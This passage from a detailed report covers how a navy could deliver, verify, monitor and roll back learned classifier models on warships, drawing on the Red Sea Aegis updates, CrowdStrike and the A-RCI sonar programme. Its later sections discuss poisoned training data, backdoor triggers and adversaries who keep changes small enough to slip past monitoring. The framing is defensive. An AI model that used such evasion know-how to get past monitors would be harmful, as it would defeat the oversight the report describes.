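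Naval forces used this cycle for "tactical and software updates" 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). The 48 hours refer to advice, while software fixes took between two weeks and three months to reach the fleet, according to Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks* (2024). The 55 uses therefore do not mean 55 new versions of Aegis, each delivered in two days.

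Some changes needed no new software. The destroyer USS *Stockdale* adjusted its radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it sailed into danger, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

| Type of change | Red Sea example | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics and settings | The *Stockdale*'s radar adjustments | Hours before a battle; 48 hours for feedback after one |
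| Combat-system software | Aegis changes that help destroyers counter drones | Two weeks to three months; "days" in the supplier's later account |
| Learned models | None reported | – |

*US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reports that the Navy would not describe the Aegis changes, citing security. Some may have involved a learned model, but there is no public evidence of it. The Red Sea cycle shows that the Navy can get data off a ship and software onto it during a war. New weights would also require retraining and testing, so the two weeks to three months for software are a better guide to how long new weights would take than the 48 hours for advice.

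### Sending files over weak links

The frigate's weights file is small enough to send over almost any link. Even at 2,400 bits a second, it would take less than three minutes. A larger image model of 200 megabytes would take nearly seven hours at 64,000 bits a second. If the link broke at random about once an hour, the chance of sending the whole file without interruption would be about 1 in 1,000.

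The sender can instead split the file into 200 pieces of one megabyte, each of which takes about two minutes:

1. The manifest lists the hash of every piece, which adds 6,400 bytes.
2. The ship checks each piece as it arrives and keeps the good ones.
3. After a break, the ship reports which pieces it lacks, and the sender continues from there.
4. When the ship has every piece, it joins them and checks the hash of the complete file.

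Each break now wastes about a minute of sending time instead of several hours. Leidos also told Breaking Defense that its prototype sends applications in smaller chunks over weak links.

A ship keeping radio silence can't report which pieces of an update it missed. The sender can instead repeat the broadcast and add spare pieces calculated from the others. For example, if two pieces were the numbers 5 and 9, the spare could be their sum, 14. A ship that received only 5 and 14 could subtract to recover the 9.

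### Crossing between networks

The update may arrive on a network with a different classification from the combat system's. Navies publish little about how files cross between the two networks, but the usual device is a guard, a computer that lets through only files that meet fixed rules. Some guards use a one-way link, with a light transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, so that no secrets can leak back.

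A weights-only file is easy for a guard to check because it contains only a short header and a known quantity of numbers. A guard cannot inspect an encrypted file without decrypting it, and a guard that decrypts the weights needs as much protection as the combat system. The ship should assemble and check the complete file before sending it to the combat system, because a one-way link cannot carry back a request for a missing piece.

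When the link is jammed or too slow, a helicopter or supply ship can bring the update on a drive. A drive may be better even when the link works, because a complete software release of 100 gigabytes would take more than four and a half days to send at 2 megabits a second. The signatures protect the update on a drive just as they do over the air, but the drive could also carry other malicious files. The crew should therefore first read the drive on an isolated computer that copies only the files in the manifest. The navy should encrypt the drive and send the key separately, in case somebody loses or steals the drive.

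### Installing the new model beside the old one

If the frigate's computer overwrote the old weights and lost power halfway through, the ship would have no working classifier. A safer installation keeps both models:

1. **Verify.** The computer checks the signatures and hashes, and confirms that the update matches this type of ship and the code already aboard.
2. **Load.** It loads the new model into separate memory while the old one continues to classify contacts.
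3. **Test.** It runs the new model on 200 stored contacts and compares the scores with those the testers obtained ashore. They should agree except for rounding.
4. **Compare.** Both models classify live contacts for an hour, but only the old model's answers reach the combat system. An operator looks at the disagreements.
5. **Switch.** At a quiet moment, an officer orders the change, and the combat system starts using the new model's answers.
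6. **Keep.** The old model stays in storage with its code and settings, because old weights may not work with newer code.

Testing the model on stored contacts shows only whether it behaves on the ship as it did ashore, not whether it is a good model. A large difference between the ship and shore scores would suggest mismatched code, wrong units or a faulty processor. Contacts that the crew is already following may change labels when the ship switches to the new model, so the operator should have a list of them in advance.

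*Applying a DEVelopment OPerationS (DevOps) Reference Architecture* (Rothenhaus, De Soto and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar methods for the U.S. Navy's shipboard networks. Two versions of a data-analysis program would run at once, and the crew would keep the more successful one. According to the paper, the technology already existed but the Navy had yet to use it fully.

Combat systems have since become better suited to this approach. Virtualised software runs on a simulated computer instead of depending on particular hardware, so a new version is easier to start beside the old one. The destroyer USS *Winston S. Churchill* was the first ship with a fully virtualised Aegis system to shoot down an air target, according to NAVSEA's *Virtualized Combat System Completes Critical Navy First* (2024). Another destroyer, USS *William P. Lawrence*, received a virtualised upgrade of its anti-submarine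 software in two days, Seapower reports. The first release of the Integrated Combat System also supports containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin Advances Navy Combat Architecture With First ICS-Enabled Baseline Delivery*.

### Who on board may refuse an update

When engineers installed software in person, the crew could test it with them before accepting it. Neither NIWC Pacific nor Lockheed Martin explains who aboard can refuse an update that arrives over the air.

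On the frigate, the officer on watch could have the right to stop an installation at any time before the switch. The combat systems officer could postpone it for up to three days, for example while the ship is within range of enemy missiles. Only the captain could delay it longer or refuse it, and would have to give the release authority a reason as soon as the ship could transmit.

The captain should have the final decision because staff ashore may not know what the ship will face that night. But the captain cannot judge the weights and may not know how badly the old model performs against a new drone. The update should therefore come with a plain statement of what the ship risks by waiting. Without one, a busy crew may keep postponing installation, and after three missed updates the frigate would be running a model at least three months out of date.

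### Blocking old versions without trapping the crew

Suppose release 147 of the classifier has a weakness that an enemy knows about, and release 148 corrects it. Release 147 still has valid signatures, so an insider could reinstall it. To prevent this, a tamper-resistant chip can store the number of the highest release installed so far, and the ship's computer can refuse any release with a lower number.

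The same rule can trap the crew. If release 148 starts to label fishing boats as missiles, the computer will refuse to go back to 147, even though the old model is still in storage. NIWC Pacific mentions that its command-and-control software can return to a previous version, but not how it keeps an attacker from doing the same. The navy has several ways to allow an approved return:

| Method | Works without a link to shore? | What an attacker could misuse |
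|---|---|---|
| Staff ashore sign the old weights again as release 149 | No | Nothing, without enough signing keys |
| Each update names the oldest release still allowed | Yes | Any stored release that is still allowed |
| Each update includes a signed permit for one return to one named release | Yes | That one return |
| Two officers override the block with physical keys | Yes | Any stored release, if both officers are disloyal or deceived |

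A permit to return to the previous release is probably the best choice for a ship that may lose contact. Release 148 would arrive with a permit to return once to 147, which the captain and the combat systems officer would have to use together. The stored release number would stay at 148, so the computer would still reject 146, and the permit would expire when the ship installed release 149. While the link works, staff ashore can instead sign the old weights again, which leaves less for an insider to misuse.

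If release 147 has a dangerous weakness, the release authority should leave out its permit or name an older, safer release. If no safe release exists, the crew has to choose between a faulty release 148 and no model. The frigate therefore needs another way to classify contacts, such as older software with fixed rules, and a crew that practises using it. Sam Tangredi of the U.S. Naval War College similarly told Defense One that a good captain already knows what to do when a high-technology system fails at the worst moment.

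### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells computer security software, sent its customers a data file that made Windows computers crash. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had affected about 8.5 million devices, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

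The file contained settings for detecting attacks, not code. CrowdStrike released new code in stages, first on its own computers and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It took none of these precautions with data files.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the data files, which could refer to 21 input values, and the code on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Four earlier files had worked because they accepted anything in the 21st place, so the code never looked for a value there. The file of 19 July required a particular value, so the code tried to read a 21st entry that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The automated tests had missed the fault because they too accepted anything in the 21st place.

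New weights could expose a hidden fault on the frigate in the same way. For example, the classifier might have an input that the ship's code fills with a meaningless number. The number has no effect while the weights for that input are zero. If retraining changes those weights, the number starts to influence the model's answers, even though nobody has changed the code. A size check would not catch this, because the weights file is still the right size. The test on stored contacts probably would, if it ran through the ship's own code.

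The CrowdStrike case involved a data file, not a learned model. The company released its code, including its learned models, in stages, but it treated data as safer than code. A navy could make the same mistake with model weights that run on certified software. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these data files in stages, with a waiting period after each stage, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

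Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software to be online again. The frigate should therefore be able to start the old model even if the new one crashes the classifier, so the program that chooses between them must run separately from the classifier.

### From one ship to the whole class

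Suppose the navy sends an update to one of its ten frigates, to three more after a week and to the other six a week later. The navy stops the rollout as soon as any crew notices a fault. The table shows how far a fault would spread if each crew with the update had the same independent chance of noticing the fault each day.

| Daily chance that a ship notices the fault | Reaches only 1 ship | Reaches 4 ships | Reaches all 10 | Average number of ships |
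|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 52% | 45% | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 7% | 23% | 70% | 8.0 |

For the middle row, the chance that the first ship notices nothing for a week is 0.9^7, or 48%. Four ships then run the update for another week, which gives 28 daily chances to notice the fault. The chance that no ship notices it in that week is 0.9^28, or 5%. Multiplying the two gives the 2.5% chance that the fault reaches the whole class. If the navy sent the update to all ten frigates at once, every fault would reach all ten.

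Staged release works very well against crashes but poorly against rare mistakes, and it may not stop an attacker who waits at all. The malicious SolarWinds file stayed dormant for about two weeks, which would be long enough for an update to reach all ten frigates.

The last six frigates also wait two weeks for a model that recognises the new drone. In an emergency, the navy could shorten each stage to a day. If each ship had a 10% chance per day of noticing a fault, that fault would then have a 59% chance of reaching the whole class, but the navy would still catch a fault that crashed the software on the first ship.

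The first frigate should meet many kinds of contact without being in immediate danger. A ship in port would be safe but would test little. The U.S. Navy took a similar approach in 2024, when the *Abraham Lincoln* carrier strike group tested Aegis changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East, according to Eckstein. Aviation Week reports that deployed ships received such fixes before the rest of the fleet.

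### Captured uncrewed vessels

Uncrewed boats and underwater drones may carry learned models too, and nobody is aboard to refuse an update or destroy the weights before the vessel is captured. Two executives at the consulting firm Booz Allen have proposed that software on each vessel find, install and test its own updates, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Execs Say Navy UV Fleets Need Rapid, Secure Updating*. If a vessel lost its connection to the cloud, technicians could download the updates to laptops and forward them by tactical radio.

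The executives say it is impractical to fit every vessel with the encryption equipment that the NSA certifies for the most sensitive uses. They suggest software that checks where each update comes from and denies access to data if an enemy captures the vessel. This is a supplier's proposal, and denying access is hard because a model has to be readable in memory while it runs, and a captor can take the computer apart, as the attacks on secure enclaves showed.

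A vessel could keep its decryption key only in memory that loses its contents without power, and erase the key if somebody opens the case. It could also require a new key by radio every three days. This would limit what a captor could read later, but an enemy could disable the model by jamming the radio for three days. A longer interval would keep the model working through more jamming but give a captor more time before the key expired.

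The navy should therefore assume that an enemy will eventually read some of these weights. Giving the vessels a simpler model than the frigate's, trained on less sensitive recordings, would reduce what the enemy learns. Retraining after a capture gives only limited protection, because decoys that fool one model often fool another trained on similar data.

The only update keys on a captured vessel should be the public ones that check updates, so its captor could not forge an update for the frigate. But the vessel may also contain the secret key it uses to sign its own recordings. The captor could use that key to send the navy false training data, so the navy should stop accepting recordings signed with that key as soon as it unexpectedly loses contact with the vessel.

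## Monitoring the model and recovering from a bad update

The tests ashore used recorded and simulated contacts, so the example frigate's crew may be the first people to see how a new model handles real ones. They will notice if an update crashes the classifier, but they probably won't notice if its error rate rises from two contacts in a hundred to four, unless the ship keeps records and somebody counts the errors.

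### What to record on board

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for operators of civilian infrastructure such as dams and wastewater plants. They advise these operators to log a model's inputs and outputs with the time of each, and to keep the model's entries distinct from those of people. On the frigate, each entry could contain:

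- the time, the contact's track number and the 20 values that went into the model
- the model's score for each of the five possible answers, the highest of which is its confidence
- the operator's own decision and the evidence for it, such as a sighting through binoculars
- the hash of the weights in use

The hash lets engineers sort errors by model version even if somebody has mislabelled a release. The log should also distinguish answers that an operator confirmed from answers that nobody checked. Otherwise, if the watch is too busy to correct any errors, the model will appear to have made none.

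Such an entry takes about 200 bytes. If the model reclassifies 50 contacts every second, the log grows by 864 megabytes a day, so a one-terabyte drive would hold more than three years of entries. The frigate's cameras produce far more data, at 216 gigabytes a day. The ship should keep the original sensor recordings at least for contacts where the operator and the model disagreed. It should also sign the log as it signs its recordings, because an intruder who can edit the log can hide a bad model.

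### Running the old model beside the new one

During installation, the frigate runs the old and new models together for an hour. It could keep the old model running in the background for the rest of the month, with only the new model's answers reaching the combat system. Engineers could then count how often the two models disagree without waiting to learn which was right.

In the earlier test on 10,000 contacts, exactly one of the two models was right on 400, so they disagreed on at least 4%. If they disagree on 12% at sea, the contacts, the sensors or the software must differ from those in the test. The crew can also double-check the contacts on which the models disagree. With 20 contacts a day and a 4% disagreement rate, this adds less than one check a day on average.

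This comparison misses errors that both models make, and two models trained on almost the same archive will share many. NCSC-NZ warns that a comparison is invalid if somebody has also poisoned the reference data. The older model the navy keeps for backdoor searches could run in the background as a third point of comparison.

The U.S. Navy has shown that a ship can carry a second copy of its combat system. *Ready for the Fight* (Duffie, 2019) describes the Aegis Virtual Twin, which runs all the Aegis code on a few extra servers without interfering with the ship's own system. Aboard the destroyer USS *Thomas Hudner*, the Navy used the twin to carry out an air-defence engagement and to show that a software update could be tested and deployed in less than 24 hours. According to Janes, James Geurts, then the Navy's acquisition chief, said that a twin could test algorithms while the main system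 went through certification. Without one, he said, the Navy would probably have to take a ship out of the fleet.

NUWC Division Newport's *Submarine Combat Control System Virtual Twin (vTwin) achieves major milestones* (2020) reports that a similar twin on an American submarine ran a machine-learning application. *Virtualized Submarine Combat Control System created and fielded by US Navy* (Macey, 2021) adds that the twin needed only a quarter of the original system's hardware. These were demonstrations, and none of the accounts describes a comparison between two versions of a learned model.

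### Contacts that nobody identifies

To count the model's errors, engineers need to know what each contact really was. A merchant ship may come close enough for the crew to read its name. But an intercepted missile falls into the sea in pieces, and a submarine contact may fade before anyone confirms it. If the model labels a reconnaissance drone as a seabird and the drone flies home, the crew may never learn of the error. They will therefore discover false alarms more often than misses.

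Hospitals have a related problem, which *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) and *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) examine. If a model warns that a patient is in danger and the doctors treat him successfully, the warning looks like a mistake. Simply counting errors can therefore produce too many alarms about the model, or too few.

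One remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of case that people seldom check. Suppose the frigate's model classifies 100 contacts as threats and 900 as harmless. The crew identifies 80 of the supposed threats and finds 8 errors, and identifies 45 of the supposedly harmless contacts and finds 2 errors. The raw error rate is 10 out of 125, or 8%. But each checked threat represents 1.25 contacts and each checked harmless contact represents 20, so the estimated total is 8 × 1.25 + 2 × 20 = 50 errors, or 5% of all contacts. About 40 of these estimated errors are threats that the model classified as harmless.

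This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two misses. It also assumes that the crew chose which harmless contacts to check roughly at random. The ship's software could choose them instead, since a tired operator will tend to pick the easy ones.

Engineers can do some monitoring without knowing the correct outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes charts that raise an alarm when the data entering a model moves away from its usual average. Engineers can also track the model's confidence. These methods give earlier warning, but unusual inputs do not always cause errors, and a model with a backdoor may classify a drone as a seabird with high confidence.

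### A cumulative-sum test

Suppose a later version of the classifier normally gets 2% of contacts wrong, and the navy wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. At the normal rate, 600 identified contacts a month would produce 12 errors on average. If the navy raised an alarm whenever the count exceeded 12, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about four months out of ten. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) likewise found that a naive test of accuracy gave many false alarms, while tests based on a cumulative sum kept false alarms to the intended rate.

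A cumulative-sum test keeps a running score, which starts at zero and never goes below it:

- For each error, add ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, because an error is twice as likely at a 4% error rate as at 2%.
- For each correct answer, subtract 0.0206, which comes from ln(0.96/0.98).

At the normal error rate of 2%, a typical run of 50 contacts contains one error and 49 correct answers. The error adds 0.693 to the score and the correct answers subtract 1.010, so the score tends to fall back to zero. At a 4% error rate, 25 contacts typically contain one error and 24 correct answers, and the score rises by about 0.198.

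The navy must also choose the score that sets off the alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts how the mathematician Gary Lorden analysed this test in 1971. He showed that, when false alarms have to be very rare, no other test responds appreciably faster in the worst case. If the navy will accept a false alarm no more than once in 100,000 contacts on average, it can set the threshold at the natural logarithm of 100,000, which is 11.51. The score rises by 0.198 for every 25 contacts, so the average delay is about:

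25 × 11.51 / 0.198 ≈ 1,450 contacts

By then the model will have made about 58 errors instead of the usual 29.

The delay is long because each of the frigate's contacts provides only 0.0079 units of evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the same formula to detect when a language model starts inventing facts. There, each word fragment provides about 3.5 units, and the shortest possible average delay is 1.3 fragments, though the limit on false alarms is much looser.

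Accepting more false alarms shortens the detection delay only modestly. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. By the simple formula, a limit of one false alarm in 2,000 contacts would still mean a delay of about 960 contacts, so allowing fifty times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only a third.

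The formula is cautious, however, and with a threshold of 11.51 the real interval between false alarms would be more than ten million contacts. Engineers can find a less cautious threshold by simulation, one of the methods mentioned in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012). A threshold a little above 6 would give about one false alarm in 100,000 contacts and a delay of roughly 700 contacts. The calculations below still use 11.51.

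### A quiet patrol and a battle

Navies don't publish how many contacts a ship identifies each day, so the table uses assumed figures of 20 on a quiet patrol and 500 in heavy fighting. It also gives the delay for larger rises in the error rate.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Contacts needed | Quiet patrol | Heavy fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,450 | 73 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 227 | 11 days | 11 hours |
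| 50% | 34 | 2 days | Under 2 hours |

The test quickly detects a badly broken model, but on a quiet patrol it would usually miss a doubling of the error rate, because the navy replaces the model after a month, or 600 contacts, and the count starts again. If the crew learned the identity of only one contact in five, detecting the doubling would take a year.

Late information adds to the delay. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives a similar example from surgery, in which doctors perform one operation a day, monitor for a doubling of the odds of death, and learn each outcome only after 30 days. If the frigate's crew also had to wait 30 days to learn what each contact was, the alarm would come after 103 days instead of 73.

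Pooling the results of all ten frigates would help most. Together they would identify 200 contacts a day and detect a rise to 4% in about a week. A ship's twenty daily log entries take up only 4 kilobytes, so it can send them over almost any link unless it is keeping radio silence. The navy should still keep a separate score for each ship, because nine healthy frigates would mask a faulty radar on the tenth.

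In a battle, even two hours may be too long. If thirty drones attack within an hour, the fight will be over before the test has its 34 contacts. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning to a system without AI. The frigate's threshold could be two errors among the first ten threats that the crew identifies. A healthy model would reach that threshold about 1.6% of the time, and a model with a 50% error rate about 99% of the time. A model with a 4% error rate would reach it only 6% of the time, so this rule catches only serious failures.

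An enemy can also keep the change small. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies a change that shrinks as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter. On the frigate, the score falls on average when fewer than about 2.9% of answers are wrong, so a rise from 2% to 2.5% would probably never set off an alarm. A test designed to detect that rise would need about 19,500 contacts, or more than two and a half years of quiet patrols. A backdoor with a rare trigger would not change the error rate until the enemy used it.

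### Finding the cause

An alarm shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. The NSA's rule of thumb that abrupt changes suggest an attack is little help here, because a sensor fault, a new enemy tactic or a bad update can also cause an abrupt change. The table lists more specific checks, inferred from how the frigate's model and sensors work rather than from reported naval cases.

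| Cause | What it looks like | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Errors rise over weeks or months on several ships, often with a change of season, waters or shipping | The old model also does worse on recent contacts, but both models still do well on stored ones |
| New enemy tactic | Errors appear suddenly, on one type of contact in one area | Other sensors or intelligence confirm that these contacts behave in a new way |
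| Sensor fault | One ship makes errors on many types of contact | Another sensor or a nearby ship measures the same contact differently |
| Bad update | Errors begin at installation on every ship with that version | The old model gets the same contacts right, and repeating the training from its record reproduces the fault |
| Deliberate tampering | Errors help the enemy, or have an odd feature in common, but may resemble any of the other causes | The hash of the running weights is wrong, repeated training gives a different model, or the provenance records show an unexplained change |

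Suppose that the frigate's model misidentifies 6 of 30 drones in a week. The crew can make the first checks within minutes. The ship's computer recalculates the hash of the weights in memory and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If the two differ, the model has changed since installation. Someone may have altered it, or a memory chip may be failing, so the crew should reload the file and see whether the mismatch returns.

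If the hash is correct, the computer runs the model on the 200 contacts stored for installation tests. Scores that differ from last time suggest a fault in the ship's software or processor. If the scores are the same, the crew runs the old model on the six drones. If the old model recognises all six, the update is the likely cause. If the old model fails too, the problem is probably in the sensor or the drones, and a second sensor can help the crew decide which.

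Poisoned training data is the hardest cause to find, because the hash will be correct and repeating the training will reproduce the fault. The fault will look like an ordinary bad update until somebody examines the recordings. Engineers should look for a feature that the six drones share, such as an unusual radio pulse, and search the archive for it.

### Recovery, step by step

Public sources describe no case of a navy recalling a learned model from its ships. The frigate's navy could proceed in this order:

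1. **Switch.** The captain changes to an older model, or to fixed rules and human judgement. The suspect model stays in memory but no longer sends answers to the combat system, because a restart could erase evidence.
2. **Find.** Staff ashore list every ship with the suspect version, as well as uncrewed boats, shore trainers and spare drives. They also list every later model that started from its weights.
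3. **Revoke.** The release authority signs a notice that names the version's hash and the version to use instead.
4. **Preserve.** Each crew copies the weights from memory and from storage, along with the logs and the sensor recordings. It sends the hashes of these copies ashore so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
5. **Trace.** Engineers find the first release with the fault and compare its training record with that of the release before.
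6. **Retrain.** They build a new model from clean data and put it through the usual tests and approval.

A revocation notice should need two of the three signatures, just as an update does. If one stolen key were enough to sign it, an enemy could disable the classifier on all ten frigates just before an attack. The notice should stop a ship's computer from loading the revoked version again, but the captain should decide when to disconnect a model that is already running.

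A navy should release an update in stages but revoke a bad one on every ship at once. An enemy who learns that one ship has stopped using a model with a backdoor may trigger the backdoor on the others before they stop too. The navy can include the revocation notice in its encrypted broadcast to the fleet. A ship under radio silence can't confirm that it has switched models, so fleet commanders should assume it is still running the bad one until it confirms the switch.

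### Why earlier versions may also be spoiled

Release 147, the obvious replacement for release 148, may have the same fault. Each release is trained on an archive that grows every month, so a poisoned recording affects every release trained after it was added. The NSA also warns that inaccurate data can compromise a model and any later model built on it.

Suppose an enemy has added ten poisoned recordings a month since release 120, so that release 129 was trained on 100 of them and release 144 on 250. Souly and colleagues found that the threshold for language models lies somewhere between those two numbers. If it also held for radar contacts, the backdoor would start to work between releases 130 and 144. The crew might not notice it until release 148, when the enemy first uses the trigger.

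Engineers can find the first release that fails by running the misidentified contacts through every stored version. That takes seconds for a small classifier. For a large image model, they can test the middle release, discard the half that cannot contain the first failure, and repeat. This takes about eight runs for 148 releases. But the contamination may have begun before the first failure. If release 135 is the first to fail but release 120 was the first to include poisoned recordings, the last clean release is 119, not 134.

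Release 119 is 29 months older than release 148 and may not recognise threats that appeared in between. The captain could use it with fixed rules for the newer drones, such as treating anything small, low and approaching as a threat until the crew has looked at it. Birds will cause many false alarms, but probably only for the few days that retraining takes.

Engineers have to decide which recordings are clean enough to train the new model. They may know only that the poisoned recordings came from one strait, where the fleet made 6,000 of the archive's 100,000 recordings. They can leave out all 6,000 and check by hand any that show a rare threat. They should start training from release 119's weights or from scratch, not from release 147's weights. They also have to check the test recordings from that strait for the same false labels.

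### Fighting without the model

After a bad update, the crew must first do the classifier's work themselves or rely on a much older model, perhaps during an attack. Babick, a retired American naval officer, warns in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* of a "dependency trap", in which sailors can no longer do a task without AI. He gives the example of satellite navigation, which weakened the fleet's skill at navigating by the stars within a generation. He says the Navy is still working to recover that skill.

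Babick wants a ship's executive officer, the second-in-command, to ask before accepting any AI tool whether a manual process exists, whether the crew has trained without the tool, and whether they still know how to do the work themselves. He works for EdgeRunner, an AI supplier, so his case for AI that runs without a satellite link fits his employer's business. His warning about depending on AI has no such obvious motive. CISA and its partners also warn civilian operators that relying heavily on AI may erode manual skills.

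Neither source estimates how much crew time the training would take. Suppose that each of the frigate's three watch teams has six people and spends four hours a month working without the classifier. That is 72 person-hours a month, or about 26,000 over thirty years, which is roughly fifteen years of full-time work for one person. Crews have few hours to spare. Babick describes sailors who work six hours on and six off for weeks on end, with training and maintenance competing for their time.

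Crews can do some of the practice ashore. The Department of War describes five trainers in San Diego and Pearl Harbor that duplicate the anti-submarine system of American destroyers and cruisers. If the frigate's navy had similar trainers, crews could practise on them with the classifier switched off, even while their ship was in a shipyard. At sea, the display could hide the model's answer on a few contacts a day until the operator had entered a decision. This would take a few minutes and would also give engineers human judgements that the model had not influenced.

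Crews need practice at surviving an attack without the model, using cruder methods such as fixed rules, help from other ships or an early withdrawal. One could reasonably object that no amount of practice will let people sort fifty drones at once, so the hours would be better spent learning to use the model well. But crews don't need to match the model to use these methods.

The exercises would also help the captain decide whether to switch off a suspect model. Suppose the crew gets 15% of contacts wrong in exercises without the classifier. A model whose error rate has risen from 2% to 4% is still much better than that, and the captain should probably keep using it if the errors appear to be random. If there are signs of tampering, the average error rate matters much less, because the enemy may have chosen which contacts the model gets wrong.

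## Keeping the ability to update for thirty years

Recovery from a bad update ends with retraining, so the example frigate's navy must still be able to build, test and sign a model in the ship's last year. By then the navy will probably have replaced most of the computers, companies and people it started with.

### The American submarine sonar programme

The longest naval precedent is Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI), which the U.S. Navy has used to modernise submarine sonar since the late 1990s. It started as a change to one combat system and grew to cover more than 60 submarines, according to DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar System* (2003). The Navy kept the existing sonar arrays and replaced their central processors with commercial computers.

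Public accounts of A-RCI describe new algorithms and displays, not retrained weights. It is therefore a precedent for organising decades of updates, but offers little guidance on how to check a learned model. Submarine updates may soon include learned models, because the Navy has asked industry for a machine-learning decision aid for its submarines' combat system, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Begins Search for Machine Learning Combat Assistants on Submarines*.

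Hardware and software follow separate schedules. In 2008 the Navy planned new software every year and new hardware every two years. DOT&E reported that by 2018 the Navy was updating both every two years, at staggered times. The Navy can therefore replace a software version without waiting for new computers, and replace a computer before its parts become impossible to buy.

The Navy now plans to change the hardware design less often. Two years after each new hardware baseline, a refresh will replace only obsolete parts, according to a notice the U.S. Navy (2026) posted in May. The 2028 hardware will share the infrastructure of the 2026 hardware, and the next new baseline is due around 2030. The sonar suite on American surface ships follows a similar schedule, with software updates every two years and hardware updates every four, according to Shephard Media's *USN and RAN to receive advanced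 anti-submarine warfare suite*.

If the frigate got new computers every four years, it would change them seven times in thirty years, and each set would receive about 48 updates. After every change, engineers would have to run the current model on the old and new computers and compare the scores, because new processors may round numbers differently.

### How the Navy judged new sonar algorithms

The panel of experts that recommended the programme wanted short rounds of building and testing, recordings of real encounters, and crews who would try out prototypes, as Johnson shows in *Changes in Submarine Sonar* (2022). Jacobus, Yan and Barrett (2002), in *Information Management*, describe the four steps that followed from this approach:

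1. Engineers survey promising algorithms from laboratories and industry, and estimate how much computing each would need.
2. They test the more mature ones on a common set of recordings from submarine exercises, and other specialists review the results.
3. They build the successful algorithms into a complete system and test it with recorded and simulated data, while sailors try it out.
4. A submarine takes the system to sea. The trial shows how the crew uses it and produces new recordings for later tests.

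Certification is a separate process that comes afterwards. Jacobus and colleagues report that synthetic data did little to reveal problems or predict how sonar algorithms would perform in the fleet. The simulators also strained the system less than real recordings, which contain noise and lost signals. The frigate's navy has the same reason to keep its recordings, however good its simulators become.

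### What the official evaluations found

*The A-RCI Process* (2004) credits A-RCI with a sevenfold improvement in the performance of towed sonar arrays and a sixtyfold fall in processing costs. But DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, looked at what crews achieved with the system and was much less impressed.

In its report for 2008, DOT&E found A-RCI better than the sonar it replaced, but had too little test data to conclude that the yearly software upgrades improved the submarines' ability to carry out their missions. The Navy had deployed a submarine with the 2006 software before finishing operational tests of it, and eight of the eleven submarines due to receive that version already had it. Most of the performance requirements dated from 1999. DOT&E also judged the system unsuitable for service because of problems with reliability, training and documentation.

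Sea trials were a poor way to compare software versions. Two submarines searched for each other, and the result depended on the water and the target as well as the software. No trial compared two versions in the same encounter. *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests* (Khoury, Clutter and Lillard, 2015) reports that in a decade of such trials, the Navy could not show a statistically significant improvement.

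Khoury and colleagues, who worked for a research institute that advises the Pentagon, moved the comparison into a laboratory. American submarines can record the voltage from each hydrophone (underwater microphone) before any software processes it, so engineers can replay the same encounter through any version of the software. Sonar operators from the fleet watched these replays and reported when they detected the other submarine. Some recordings contained no submarine, to check for false alarms. The test had 120 runs, each with one operator and one recording.

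The median detection time was 46% shorter with the newer software. The size of the gain is uncertain, with an 80% confidence interval of about 30% to 58%, but it was the first statistically significant improvement in the programme's operational tests. The newer software helped about as much as an eight-step increase in operator experience on a 20-step scale. The main limitation was that operators could use only one sonar array at a time, whereas a submarine's crew uses several.

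DOT&E found the 2013 software better than its predecessor and suitable for service. But its *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* (2022) reports that two later versions still had no operational test at sea, though the Navy had been installing them since August 2019 and November 2020. The Navy had cancelled one test because the submarine had a more urgent task. Poor connections between two test sites had also delayed the laboratory comparison.

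A-RCI shows that a navy can keep updating ships for more than 25 years, but testing may be harder to sustain than delivery. The frigate would receive 36 updates in three years, so a delay like the one DOT&E described would leave many of them without a full trial. The navy should therefore reserve ships and laboratory time years in advance for testing, as it does with shipyards.

### How signatures age

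The RSA signatures explained earlier are safe only while nobody can split a very large number into its two primes. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, could do this. It could also break signatures based on elliptic curves, the other common type. No such machine is publicly known to exist, but one may appear within thirty years. An enemy who had one could use the public key that every ship carries to calculate the secret key, then sign a malicious update.

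The American rules for replacing these methods are called CNSA 2.0. The NSA wrote them for national security systems, which include military systems that handle classified information or are critical to operations. An American frigate's combat system would almost certainly be one. Several dates apply:
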